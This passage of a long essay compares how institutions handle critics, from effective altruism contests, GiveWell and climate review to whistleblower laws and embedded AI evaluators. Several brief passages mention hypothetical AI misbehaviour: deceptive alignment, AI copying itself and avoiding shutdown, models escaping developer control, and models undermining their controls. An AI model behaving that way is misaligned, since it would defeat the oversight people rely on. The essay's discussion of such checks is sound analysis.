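One entry that won no prize, an essay published under the name Sven Rone, looks better in hindsight. Rone argued that effective altruists had a conflict of interest over Sam Bankman-Fried because they relied on his money, and that 80,000 Hours had covered him too favourably. A judge later recommended the essay as one that had nearly won a prize, and FTX collapsed within weeks. Rone had not predicted fraud, and a $5,000 prize would probably not have exposed any, but Rone had asked readers to be more sceptical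 of the movement's biggest new donor.

Carla Zoe Cremer thought the contest had taken the place of reform (*How effective altruists ignored risk*, 2023). She recounts spending an hour in William MacAskill's office in February 2022, after she and Luke Kemp had published their critique. She proposed rewards for disagreeing with leaders, disclosure of conflicts of interest, incentives for whistleblowers, and democratic control of grants by members. MacAskill told her that leaders' opinions varied. In her view, effective altruists then "patted themselves on the back" for the contest and "kept everything that actually could have made a difference just as it was".

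The organisers had more modest aims. They wanted to find errors, test important ideas, and encourage better criticism by rewarding good examples. They also agreed with part of Cremer's complaint, writing that criticism is useful only if it leads to changes. But the rules did not oblige anyone to make those changes, and the essay judges could not have reorganised the movement's grantmaking.

Cremer believes her reforms would probably have reduced the damage from FTX. This is plausible for the whistleblower incentives, since some people had warned about Bankman-Fried privately. It is less obvious for democratic grantmaking, because voters can miss a fraud as easily as professional investors did. Cremer admits that Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, evaded its own thorough rules on conflicts of interest.

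### A contest to change a funder's mind

In March 2023, Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, offered prizes for essays that might change its views on when AI would transform society and how likely a catastrophe was. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reports 135 entries and six winners, who shared $225,000. Most of the winners were less worried than the funder. One essay argued that prices in financial markets did not reflect an expectation of transformative AI in the next 30 years. Another put the chance of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims, below 1% by default.

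A reader asked how much the essays had changed Open Philanthropy's views. Schukraft replied that its staff held various opinions and that he wouldn't say the essays had moved the judges "a ton". Another reader asked whether any entry had changed a judge's mind. Mowshowitz expected most of the work to be wasted because the judges had not said which arguments they accepted and which they only thought were well put.

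A judge can honestly award a prize to the best argument against her own view and still think the argument is wrong. But then outsiders learn little from the prize, and a critic can't tell what would have persuaded her. In its prize announcement, Open Philanthropy didn't name any grant it would now make or refuse.

Open Philanthropy did support sceptics in other ways. It gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for a 2022 tournament that had produced low estimates of AI risk, and called the results the best recent challenge to its worldview. It had already recommended $6.3 million for the institute's research after the tournament.

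### Checking GiveWell's sums

GiveWell, a charity evaluator with close ties to effective altruism, has published better evidence of how it responded to criticism. In July 2022, three researchers at the Happier Lives Institute, a nonprofit that studies wellbeing, examined GiveWell's estimate of the benefits of treating children for intestinal worms. GiveWell had assumed that treatment would raise the children's adult earnings by the same amount every year, but the researchers argued that the benefit fades over time.

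GiveWell agreed in part. It expected to cut its estimate of deworming's cost-effectiveness by 10–30%, and calculated that if it had done so in 2019, it would have recommended $2–8 million less for deworming since then, out of $55 million. In *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*, Cohen credits the institute for the adjustment. GiveWell said its overall opinion of deworming had not changed much. The critique won $1,000 in the effective altruists' contest and $20,000 from GiveWell.

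It also helped inspire GiveWell's own contest for criticism of its cost-effectiveness estimates. GiveWell received 49 eligible entries, and a researcher extracted 100 separate suggestions from them and recorded what the staff planned to do about each. One of the two first-prize entries, on water chlorination, was likely to change an estimate by about 5–10%. GiveWell didn't expect to add or drop any recommended charity as a result.

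The largest changes came from criticism by GiveWell's own staff. In 2023 they looked for flaws in their research on their four top charities, a practice known as red teaming, and found four mistakes and ten subjects that needed more work. GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, published in December 2025, estimates that this led GiveWell to make about $37 million in additional grants in 2024 and to turn down about $20 million that it would otherwise have approved. Its grants that year came to about $340 million.

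Most of the difference came from comparing several sources of disease data instead of trusting one. GiveWell found that its usual source greatly underestimated malaria in Chad, and it gave more than $29 million to prevention there. The staff had also decided that they talked to too few outside experts. They spent 240 days at conferences and on site visits in 2024, up from 60 the year before.

These are GiveWell's own rough estimates of what it would otherwise have done, and a changed grant is not necessarily a better one. Still, its staff had assigned themselves the role of critic, which Nemeth's results might suggest is a waste of time. The difference may be that Nemeth's devil's advocates had only arguments to offer, while GiveWell's staff could find factual errors, such as a wrong malaria figure, that matter whether or not the critic is sincere.

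### Forecasters who could not agree

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree jointly design a test that could settle the matter. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used this method on a dispute in psychology in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*. Opponents in psychology can often run the decisive experiment themselves, but people arguing about whether AI will destroy humanity by 2100 have no such experiment to run.

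The Forecasting Research Institute tried anyway in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other effective altruists suggested the worried experts. For eight weeks, the two groups read background material, argued online and by video, and looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds about the risk. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, report these medians:

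| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outdoes people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does humanity severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

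The gap between the groups shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points. Measured in log odds, which give more weight to the sceptics' low forecasts, it shrank by only 8%. Many participants said their forecasts had changed for reasons other than the arguments they heard.

Each group could summarise the other's case well, so their disagreement was not simply a misunderstanding. They also mostly agreed about the next few years. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer should close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

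Their deeper disagreement was about how to think about the future. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps, while the worried experts started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. One reader of the results thought that a long argument is probably bad if it fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records, but this is less convincing because nobody has a record of forecasting events like this.

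Later results have not given either side much support. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that 169 people answered in the 2022 tournament and that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This is evidence against the sceptics' assumption of slow change, but it is not much evidence about whether a capable AI would kill anyone.

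In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute says it hopes that questions resolving in 2030 will show whether good medium-term forecasters hold different views on extinction. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it asked a separate panel of experts and superforecasters a question they had first answered the previous summer. Repeating a question can at least show whether people respond to events, even if it doesn't show whether they respond to one another.

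### Two teams of climate sceptics

Richard Muller's group, which confirmed the warming trend after the East Anglia emails leaked, is the best-known case of outside critics checking a field's work. Muller suspected climate scientists had chosen their weather stations selectively and that growing cities and badly placed thermometers had exaggerated the warming. In 2010 he and his daughter Elizabeth founded the project that became Berkeley Earth. Its early donors included a foundation run by Charles Koch, an oil billionaire who had funded a good deal of opposition to climate policy.

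The team collected records from more than 39,000 stations, several times as many as earlier groups had used, and released its data and methods. In 2011 it reported that land had warmed by about 1 °C since the 1950s. Cities made almost no difference to the global average, and poor stations showed no more warming than good ones. The next year Muller announced that he was a converted sceptic and that humans had caused almost all of the warming.

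Few other sceptics followed him. Anthony Watts, a blogger whose volunteers had photographed badly placed stations across the United States, had promised in March 2011 to accept whatever the team found, even if it proved him wrong. When the results appeared, he objected that the team had analysed the wrong period and released its papers before peer review. Climate scientists said they had already known the answer.

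In 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, picked a team of five researchers well known for doubting mainstream climate assessments: John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. In about two months they wrote a report accepting that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but arguing that models overestimate the warming and that economists and officials exaggerate the harm. The Energy Department published it on 29 July, and the Environmental Protection Agency cited it the same day in a proposal to withdraw the government's 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public.

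More than 85 climate scientists, organised by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, replied with over 400 pages of criticism. They accused the five of choosing evidence selectively and misrepresenting other people's research. Zeke Hausfather complained that the report used a figure from one of his papers to cast doubt on climate models, though the paper had found that old models predicted warming well.

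Two campaign groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued under a law that requires federal advisory committees to have balanced membership and open meetings. Wright dissolved the team in early September, just after the public comment period closed and before the team had answered the comments. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the law. The agency withdrew the endangerment finding the next month, but it did so on legal grounds and said it was not relying on the report.

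Wright said that he had chosen the five for their rigour and had not influenced their conclusions. He may well not have needed to, because a minister who wants a particular answer can choose people who already agree with it. His defenders could fairly say that officials also choose who writes mainstream assessments, and that sceptics deserve a hearing. But the five presented their conclusions on the day the government wanted to use them, and the group disbanded before it had to answer criticism.

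Curry was on both teams. She worked on Berkeley Earth's first papers, though she publicly disagreed with how Muller presented them. Having sceptics on a team evidently doesn't determine whether it produces a useful check. Muller's team asked a question about measurements, and he changed his mind when the data contradicted him.

### Answering every comment

The IPCC lets anyone who declares relevant expertise register to review a draft report. Experts comment on the first draft, experts and governments on the second, and governments again on the final summary. The authors must answer every comment in writing, and review editors check that they have considered each one properly. The panel publishes the comments and answers once the report is out. The 2021 report on the physical science had 234 authors and received 78,007 comments.

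Authors can still respond badly to criticism. Before the 2007 report appeared, the Japanese government asked how certain the authors were of their claim that the Himalayan glaciers would probably disappear by 2035. The authors kept the claim, which was wrong. The review comments were on record, so investigators in 2010 could see that the government had questioned the claim. They recommended that review editors do more to make authors respond properly.

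AI safety researchers have no equivalent. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University examined ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations in some depth, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is small, and Navaie classified the papers alone. But if 28% of papers had such a check, a random sample of ten would have only about a 4% chance of including none that did.

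Navaie proposes a code of eight principles, one of which is independent verification. Journals, funders and laboratories would score papers against it, and researchers with dangerous or commercially secret results could disclose them at one of four levels. In a trial on eight papers, scorers agreed well, reaching 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The trial shows that people can apply the code consistently, but not that the code catches errors. Researchers who adopt it first would also do extra work that their rivals avoid. Navaie acknowledges this problem and hopes institutions can solve it together.

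### Criticism that changed a conclusion

GiveWell and Muller changed their conclusions because their questions were about specific quantities that someone could check within a year or two. They also had the authority to act on what they found, since GiveWell's staff could move the money and Muller could announce that he had been wrong. GiveWell then kept a public list of problems and scored its own progress on each, which made the criticism harder to forget.

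Open Philanthropy's judges also had influence over money, but they had not said what would persuade them. The forecasters had agreed on what would persuade them, but must wait until 2030 for most of the answers. Cremer's proposals were specific enough, but she was asking leaders to give up some of their power, and nobody had to answer her publicly. Paying critics, recruiting sincere ones or making them work for eight weeks does not seem to be enough.

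Some of GiveWell's success in this comparison must be due to its subject, because correcting a malaria estimate is much easier than deciding whether a movement has the wrong priorities. One judge in the 2022 contest suspected that the more deeply an entry questioned effective altruism, the fewer practical recommendations it offered. A field that acts only on quantified criticism could therefore become very accurate about details while leaving its strategy unexamined.

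The organisers of that contest tried a partial remedy, a follow-up deadline, with only one of the 31 winners. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, had sent a private critique to the organisation it concerned. The organisers awarded it $1,000 and encouraged him to report within twelve months how the organisation had responded, or to publish the critique if its main points were still unaddressed.

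## Ways of protecting critics and giving them independence

Nuño Sempere could set a deadline because the contest's organisers wanted his criticism. Uninvited critics need other kinds of protection, and most arrangements give them only part of it. For example, an engineer may keep her job but never get an answer to her criticism, or get one she isn't allowed to publish.

### The State Department's Dissent Channel

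Since 1971, American diplomats have been able to object to policies through the State Department's Dissent Channel. The secretary of state's planning staff must reply, normally within 30 to 60 working days, and department rules forbid reprisals. But the department doesn't have to change the policy, and the sender has no right to publish the message.

In most years, US diplomats send only a handful of messages through the State Department's Dissent Channel. One of the earliest, in April 1971, accused the Nixon administration of "moral bankruptcy" for its silence about massacres by Pakistan's army in what is now Bangladesh. Archer Blood, the consul general in Dhaka, endorsed it, and Nixon soon had him removed from his post. In January 2017, about 1,000 diplomats signed a message against President Trump's ban on travellers from seven mostly Muslim countries. Trump's press secretary, Sean Spicer,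 said publicly that they should "get with the program" or go, which The Nation's *The History of the State Department’s Dissent Channel* calls a thinly veiled threat.

In 2025 ten diplomats and aid officials used the channel to oppose the closure of USAID, the American foreign aid agency. The government still closed the agency, but the Foreign Service Journal (2026) credits the officials' message with prompting inquiries in Congress. The journal belongs to the diplomats' professional association, which gave the ten an award.

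The channel still exists, and State Department (2026) rules exempt messages sent through it from the review that employees' public statements may have to pass. But diplomats may not feel safe using it. According to AlterNet, which summarises a Politico report, officials described a pervasive fear of voicing even basic disagreements, and a promotion system that assesses their "fidelity" to the administration's goals. These are anonymous impressions, but a rule against reprisals will do little to reassure a diplomat who expects to lose a promotion for dissenting, because she would have to prove why she lost it.

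The channel is also limited to policy. The Foreign Service Journal quotes a departing official, Muntean, who complained that staff had no comparable way to object to how the department treats them.

### Nuclear engineers who disagree

A directive from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2015), which licenses American reactors, let employees and contractors file a "differing professional opinion" against an established staff view or agency practice. A panel that included one member from the dissenter's own list examined the opinion. A senior manager then had to issue a written decision, which the dissenter could appeal.

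Michael Peck, formerly the senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the procedure in 2013. He argued that the plant should stop running until its owner showed that its equipment could survive earthquakes on nearby faults. The NRC rejected his opinion in 2014 and also rejected his appeal. Peck got a reasoned answer and stayed at the agency, but others have been less sure that they are safe from reprisal. In 2018 the NRC produced an internal study of reprisals against staff who raised concerns.

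In March 2026 the agency revised the programme, partly because Congress and the president had told it to license reactors faster. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) gives the time limits in business days:

| Type of dissent | Before | New target |
|---|---|---|
| Objection while staff are still reviewing a position | 59 on average | 11–15 |
| Objection to a position the agency has already taken | 135, a target it often missed | 11–21 |

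Staff use these procedures at most ten times a year, out of thousands of decisions. Mike King, the agency's executive director for operations, said many of the issues were "not all that safety significant". The agency now ranks each objection by its importance for safety, checks whether it has answered the same point before, and frees the reviewers from other work. Two trial runs of the new process averaged 7.5 days.

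Quick answers help dissenters a lot, and having reviewers work only on dissents seems an obvious improvement. Ranking objections under the new rules is riskier, because someone has to judge how much an objection matters before anyone has examined it thoroughly, and dissenters and managers often disagree about how dangerous something is. Peck thought the faults near Diablo Canyon might make the plant unsafe, while his managers thought they had already dealt with the question.

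### The right to warn

Nuclear inspectors work for a regulator, whereas most people who know what happens inside an AI company work for that company. The thirteen current and former AI company employees who published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024 asked companies to make four commitments:

- Don't enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or take away a critic's equity.
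- Provide an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- Let employees discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Don't punish employees who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

By the end of that summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had both moved towards the letter's first request by dropping most of their non-disparagement clauses. The fourth request goes much further, because it would leave the employee to decide whether the other routes had failed. The letter had no legal force, so governments have since had to decide how much of it to put into law.

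| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for handling critical safety risks | Breaches of the act, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk | In force since January 2026 |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and contractors | Violations of federal law, security lapses, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | A bill, not a law |
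| EU AI Act and whistleblower directive | People with a work connection to an AI company | Breaches of the AI Act | Reporting channel open since November 2025; protection against retaliation due from August 2026 |

SB 53 protects reports to California's attorney general, to federal authorities, and to colleagues with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model escaping its developer's control.

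Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025. Grassley's office says that companies' non-disclosure agreements discourage people from going to the government, and that 22 groups have written to the responsible committee in support of the bill. LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, showed no progress by mid-2026, and only one of the committee's 23 members had signed on as a sponsor. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

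The European channel accepts anonymous reports and lets the EU's AI Office send follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The directive also protects some people who go public, for instance when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. SB 53 gives American employees no such protection if they go to a newspaper.

### Dangerous but legal

Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but no law forbids racing towards superintelligence, which Jacob Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of doing. SB 53 and the federal bill try to close this gap by covering serious dangers as well as violations. The EU narrows it by requiring the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so failing to do so is itself a breach.

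Because these laws refer to a "specific" danger, they leave part of the gap open. An employee who finds that her company's model will help people design a pathogen, and that managers have ignored the test results, can point to a specific danger. A colleague who has concluded after five years that the company's whole approach to alignment will fail may have only her judgement to offer, and colleagues find this kind of dissenter the easiest to dismiss. Courts have had little time to decide what counts as specific, but she would be unwise to rely on these laws.

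Lawmakers had reasons not to protect every forecast of disaster. If they had, an employer could hardly ever dismiss someone who had made one. An attorney general could also do more with a report of a concealed test result than with an opinion about the next decade.

### Assessors inside the companies

Outside critics don't need a law to protect their jobs from a company that doesn't employ them, but they do need the company to give them access. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators access like an employee's, comparing them to the supervisors who work inside banks. The following month Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had begun work. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic could not veto publication of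 the six METR staff members' conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests and says that Transluce's access is not "employee-like".

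| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| What the company may remove | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Non-public information, plus all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the assessor may say about it | Whether the company cut anything, and whether findings depended on it | How the cuts affect its conclusions | Whether the cuts meaningfully affected its conclusions |

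OpenAI's terms also require assessors to wait before publishing some findings. Transluce will take no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. If the two disagree about a cut to the report, Transluce can appeal to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company. The committee will receive the full report in any case, including any results withheld from the public, but it doesn't have to act on them.

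Access to staff is harder to arrange than access to documents. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's staff can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, Apollo's staff must tell OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to meet other staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

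Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought OpenAI had fallen well short of Altman's promise. He was most doubtful about Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. It will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, which looked to him like contract work.

The best evidence so far comes from METR's reports on Anthropic. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the private version, which METR read, called a higher figure "plausible". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those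 models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR publicly disagreed with the company that was giving it access, but readers could not judge the argument for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up, which is a real danger if METR's conclusions are right. That reason is also convenient for Anthropic, and outsiders cannot tell how far it applied to each cut.

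Under older terms, Anthropic could veto a METR review, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company removed nothing. They had seen only Anthropic's internal risk report. Assessors with more access see more confidential information that must be left out, so the number of cuts is a poor measure of independence.

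Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. Gyges notes that some METR staff have close friends at AI companies, by METR's own account, and that METR shares an office building with some companies' employees. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives METR. The essay appeared a month before Anthropic announced its terms, and the November reports are some evidence against the charge that METR would be too friendly. The objection about authority still stands, since a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot dismiss its examiners. OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and Transluce run out within months, and if OpenAI failed to renew one after a harsh report, outsiders could not be sure why.

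### Activists on the trial committees

AIDS activists pressured a research programme into including them. In 1989 members of ACT UP began attending meetings of the AIDS Clinical Trials Group, the federal network that tested most of the government's AIDS drugs, although many researchers did not want them there. After a large demonstration at the National Institutes of Health in May 1990, the network opened its meetings and gave community representatives places on its scientific committees. Hospitals running the trials set up community advisory boards where patients and activists could comment on the research.

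A seat protected activists' right to be heard before a trial began, when it was still easy to change. They argued for admitting more women, more people of colour and more people who used drugs, and for letting participants take medicines that prevented infections. Researchers had excluded many of these people to get cleaner data. Epstein recounts the activists' reply that strict rules gave desperate patients a reason to lie about what they were taking, which made the data less clean. Some leading statisticians came to much the same view, and in 1990 David Byar and colleagues recommended broader entry rules in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Some statisticians had favoured large, simple trials for years, so the activists can't take all the credit for the idea, but they built support for it.

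Treatment activists learned the vocabulary of virology, spent their weekends with officials, and increasingly thought like researchers. Activists who stayed outside accused them of being co-opted. By 1994 some of the insiders, now in the Treatment Action Group, wanted a long placebo trial that they might once have denounced as heartless.

When an activist changes her mind after reading the data, outsiders can't tell whether she learned something or was co-opted. One sign of independence is that activists still oppose the people who gave them their seats. Mark Harrington did so when he challenged the dose of saquinavir, though his seat gave him no power to stop the trial.

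It was probably good that activists had no veto. In 1991 some ACT UP members opposed a federal trial of AZT in pregnant women, partly because it seemed to treat the women merely as carriers of infection. Their complaint about neglect had merit. But in 1994 the trial showed that the drug cut transmission to babies from 25.5% to 8.3%. If those activists had been able to stop the trial, many more children would have caught HIV.

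### Money that nobody can withdraw

Critics who have seats and access still need an income. Proposals to make AI safety less dependent on Coefficient Giving differ in whose disapproval they would protect critics from.

Recruiting more donors is the simplest way to give critics independence, but it does little for a critic of Anthropic if the new donors work there. Carla Zoe Cremer's proposal to give effective altruists democratic control of grants would protect critics from a few powerful grantmakers but would leave them dependent on the majority.

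Another option is to let individual grantmakers act alone. Suppose ten of them consider a good but unpopular project, and each has a 30% chance of supporting it. Compare it with a bad project that each has a 10% chance of supporting:

| Supporters needed | Good project gets money | Bad project gets money |
|---|---|---|
| Six of ten | 5% | 0.01% |
| Two of ten | 85% | 26% |
| One of ten | 97% | 65% |

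A majority vote rejects almost everything unpopular, whether it is good or bad. Requiring two supporters looks like a fair compromise with these numbers, although real grantmakers read the same forums and are unlikely to judge independently. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already favours projects that at least one of its advisers is excited about. Most of its money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, so the advisers stay independent only as long as he wants them to.

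An endowment gives the strongest protection because the donor can't take it back. But it is expensive. At a 4% annual payout, a group that spends $2 million a year needs a $50 million endowment, about a seventh of what Coefficient committed to the whole field in 2025. An endowed critic who turns out to be wrong, or stops doing useful work, can also carry on for decades.

A compulsory levy on AI companies could fund evaluators without letting the companies choose them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recovers nearly all its budget from fees on the firms it regulates, and a reactor's owner can't stop paying because it dislikes an inspector. Under a levy, however, evaluators would depend on the government instead, and politicians have recently demanded changes to the NRC's procedure for staff dissent.

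### Leaks, mistakes and guarded conversation

All these protections have drawbacks for people other than the critic. In July 2021, 23 staff at the American embassy in Kabul warned through the Dissent Channel that the Afghan government could soon collapse. The press reported the message in August, after Kabul had fallen. When a House committee demanded a copy, the State Department resisted, arguing that diplomats would write less frankly if they expected politicians to read their messages. In 2023 it let committee members see a version without the names. That was a sensible compromise, because the public had a strong interest in knowing whether anyone had warned the government but much less interest in the names of the staff who did.

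Employers have a legitimate interest in stopping leaks, and it can be hard to tell when they are using it as a pretext. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He said the document contained ideas about safety, and that he had removed anything sensitive before sending it to outside researchers for comment. He also said that managers had been angry with him over a memo about weak security that he had shared with board members. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal. A law protecting people who disclose information would have to exclude some leaks so that companies could keep secrets, without letting them avoid the law by calling any awkward disclosure a leak.

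Rules that protect honest critics also have to protect some who are mistaken. SB 53 requires only that critics have reasonable cause for their belief, because few people would report anything if they could lose their jobs for being wrong. A wrongly accused colleague may still spend months under investigation, and if the report is anonymous, she may never learn who misunderstood her. Two-way anonymous channels such as the EU's reduce this problem by letting investigators ask the accuser for evidence.

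Engineers may also say less over lunch if a remark might appear in an assessor's report. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo may publish information from a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This keeps gossip out of Apollo's findings, but it also lets OpenAI hold back an accurate account that nobody else can verify, though Apollo can at least report OpenAI's refusal.

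In June 2025 the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank, brought together former NRC commissioners, managers and staff to discuss the agency's culture, including its procedure for differing opinions. The discussion followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not say who said it. That makes it easier for a former manager to admit that the procedure failed under her, but readers can't tell whether a complaint came from the manager or from someone whose objection she had rejected.
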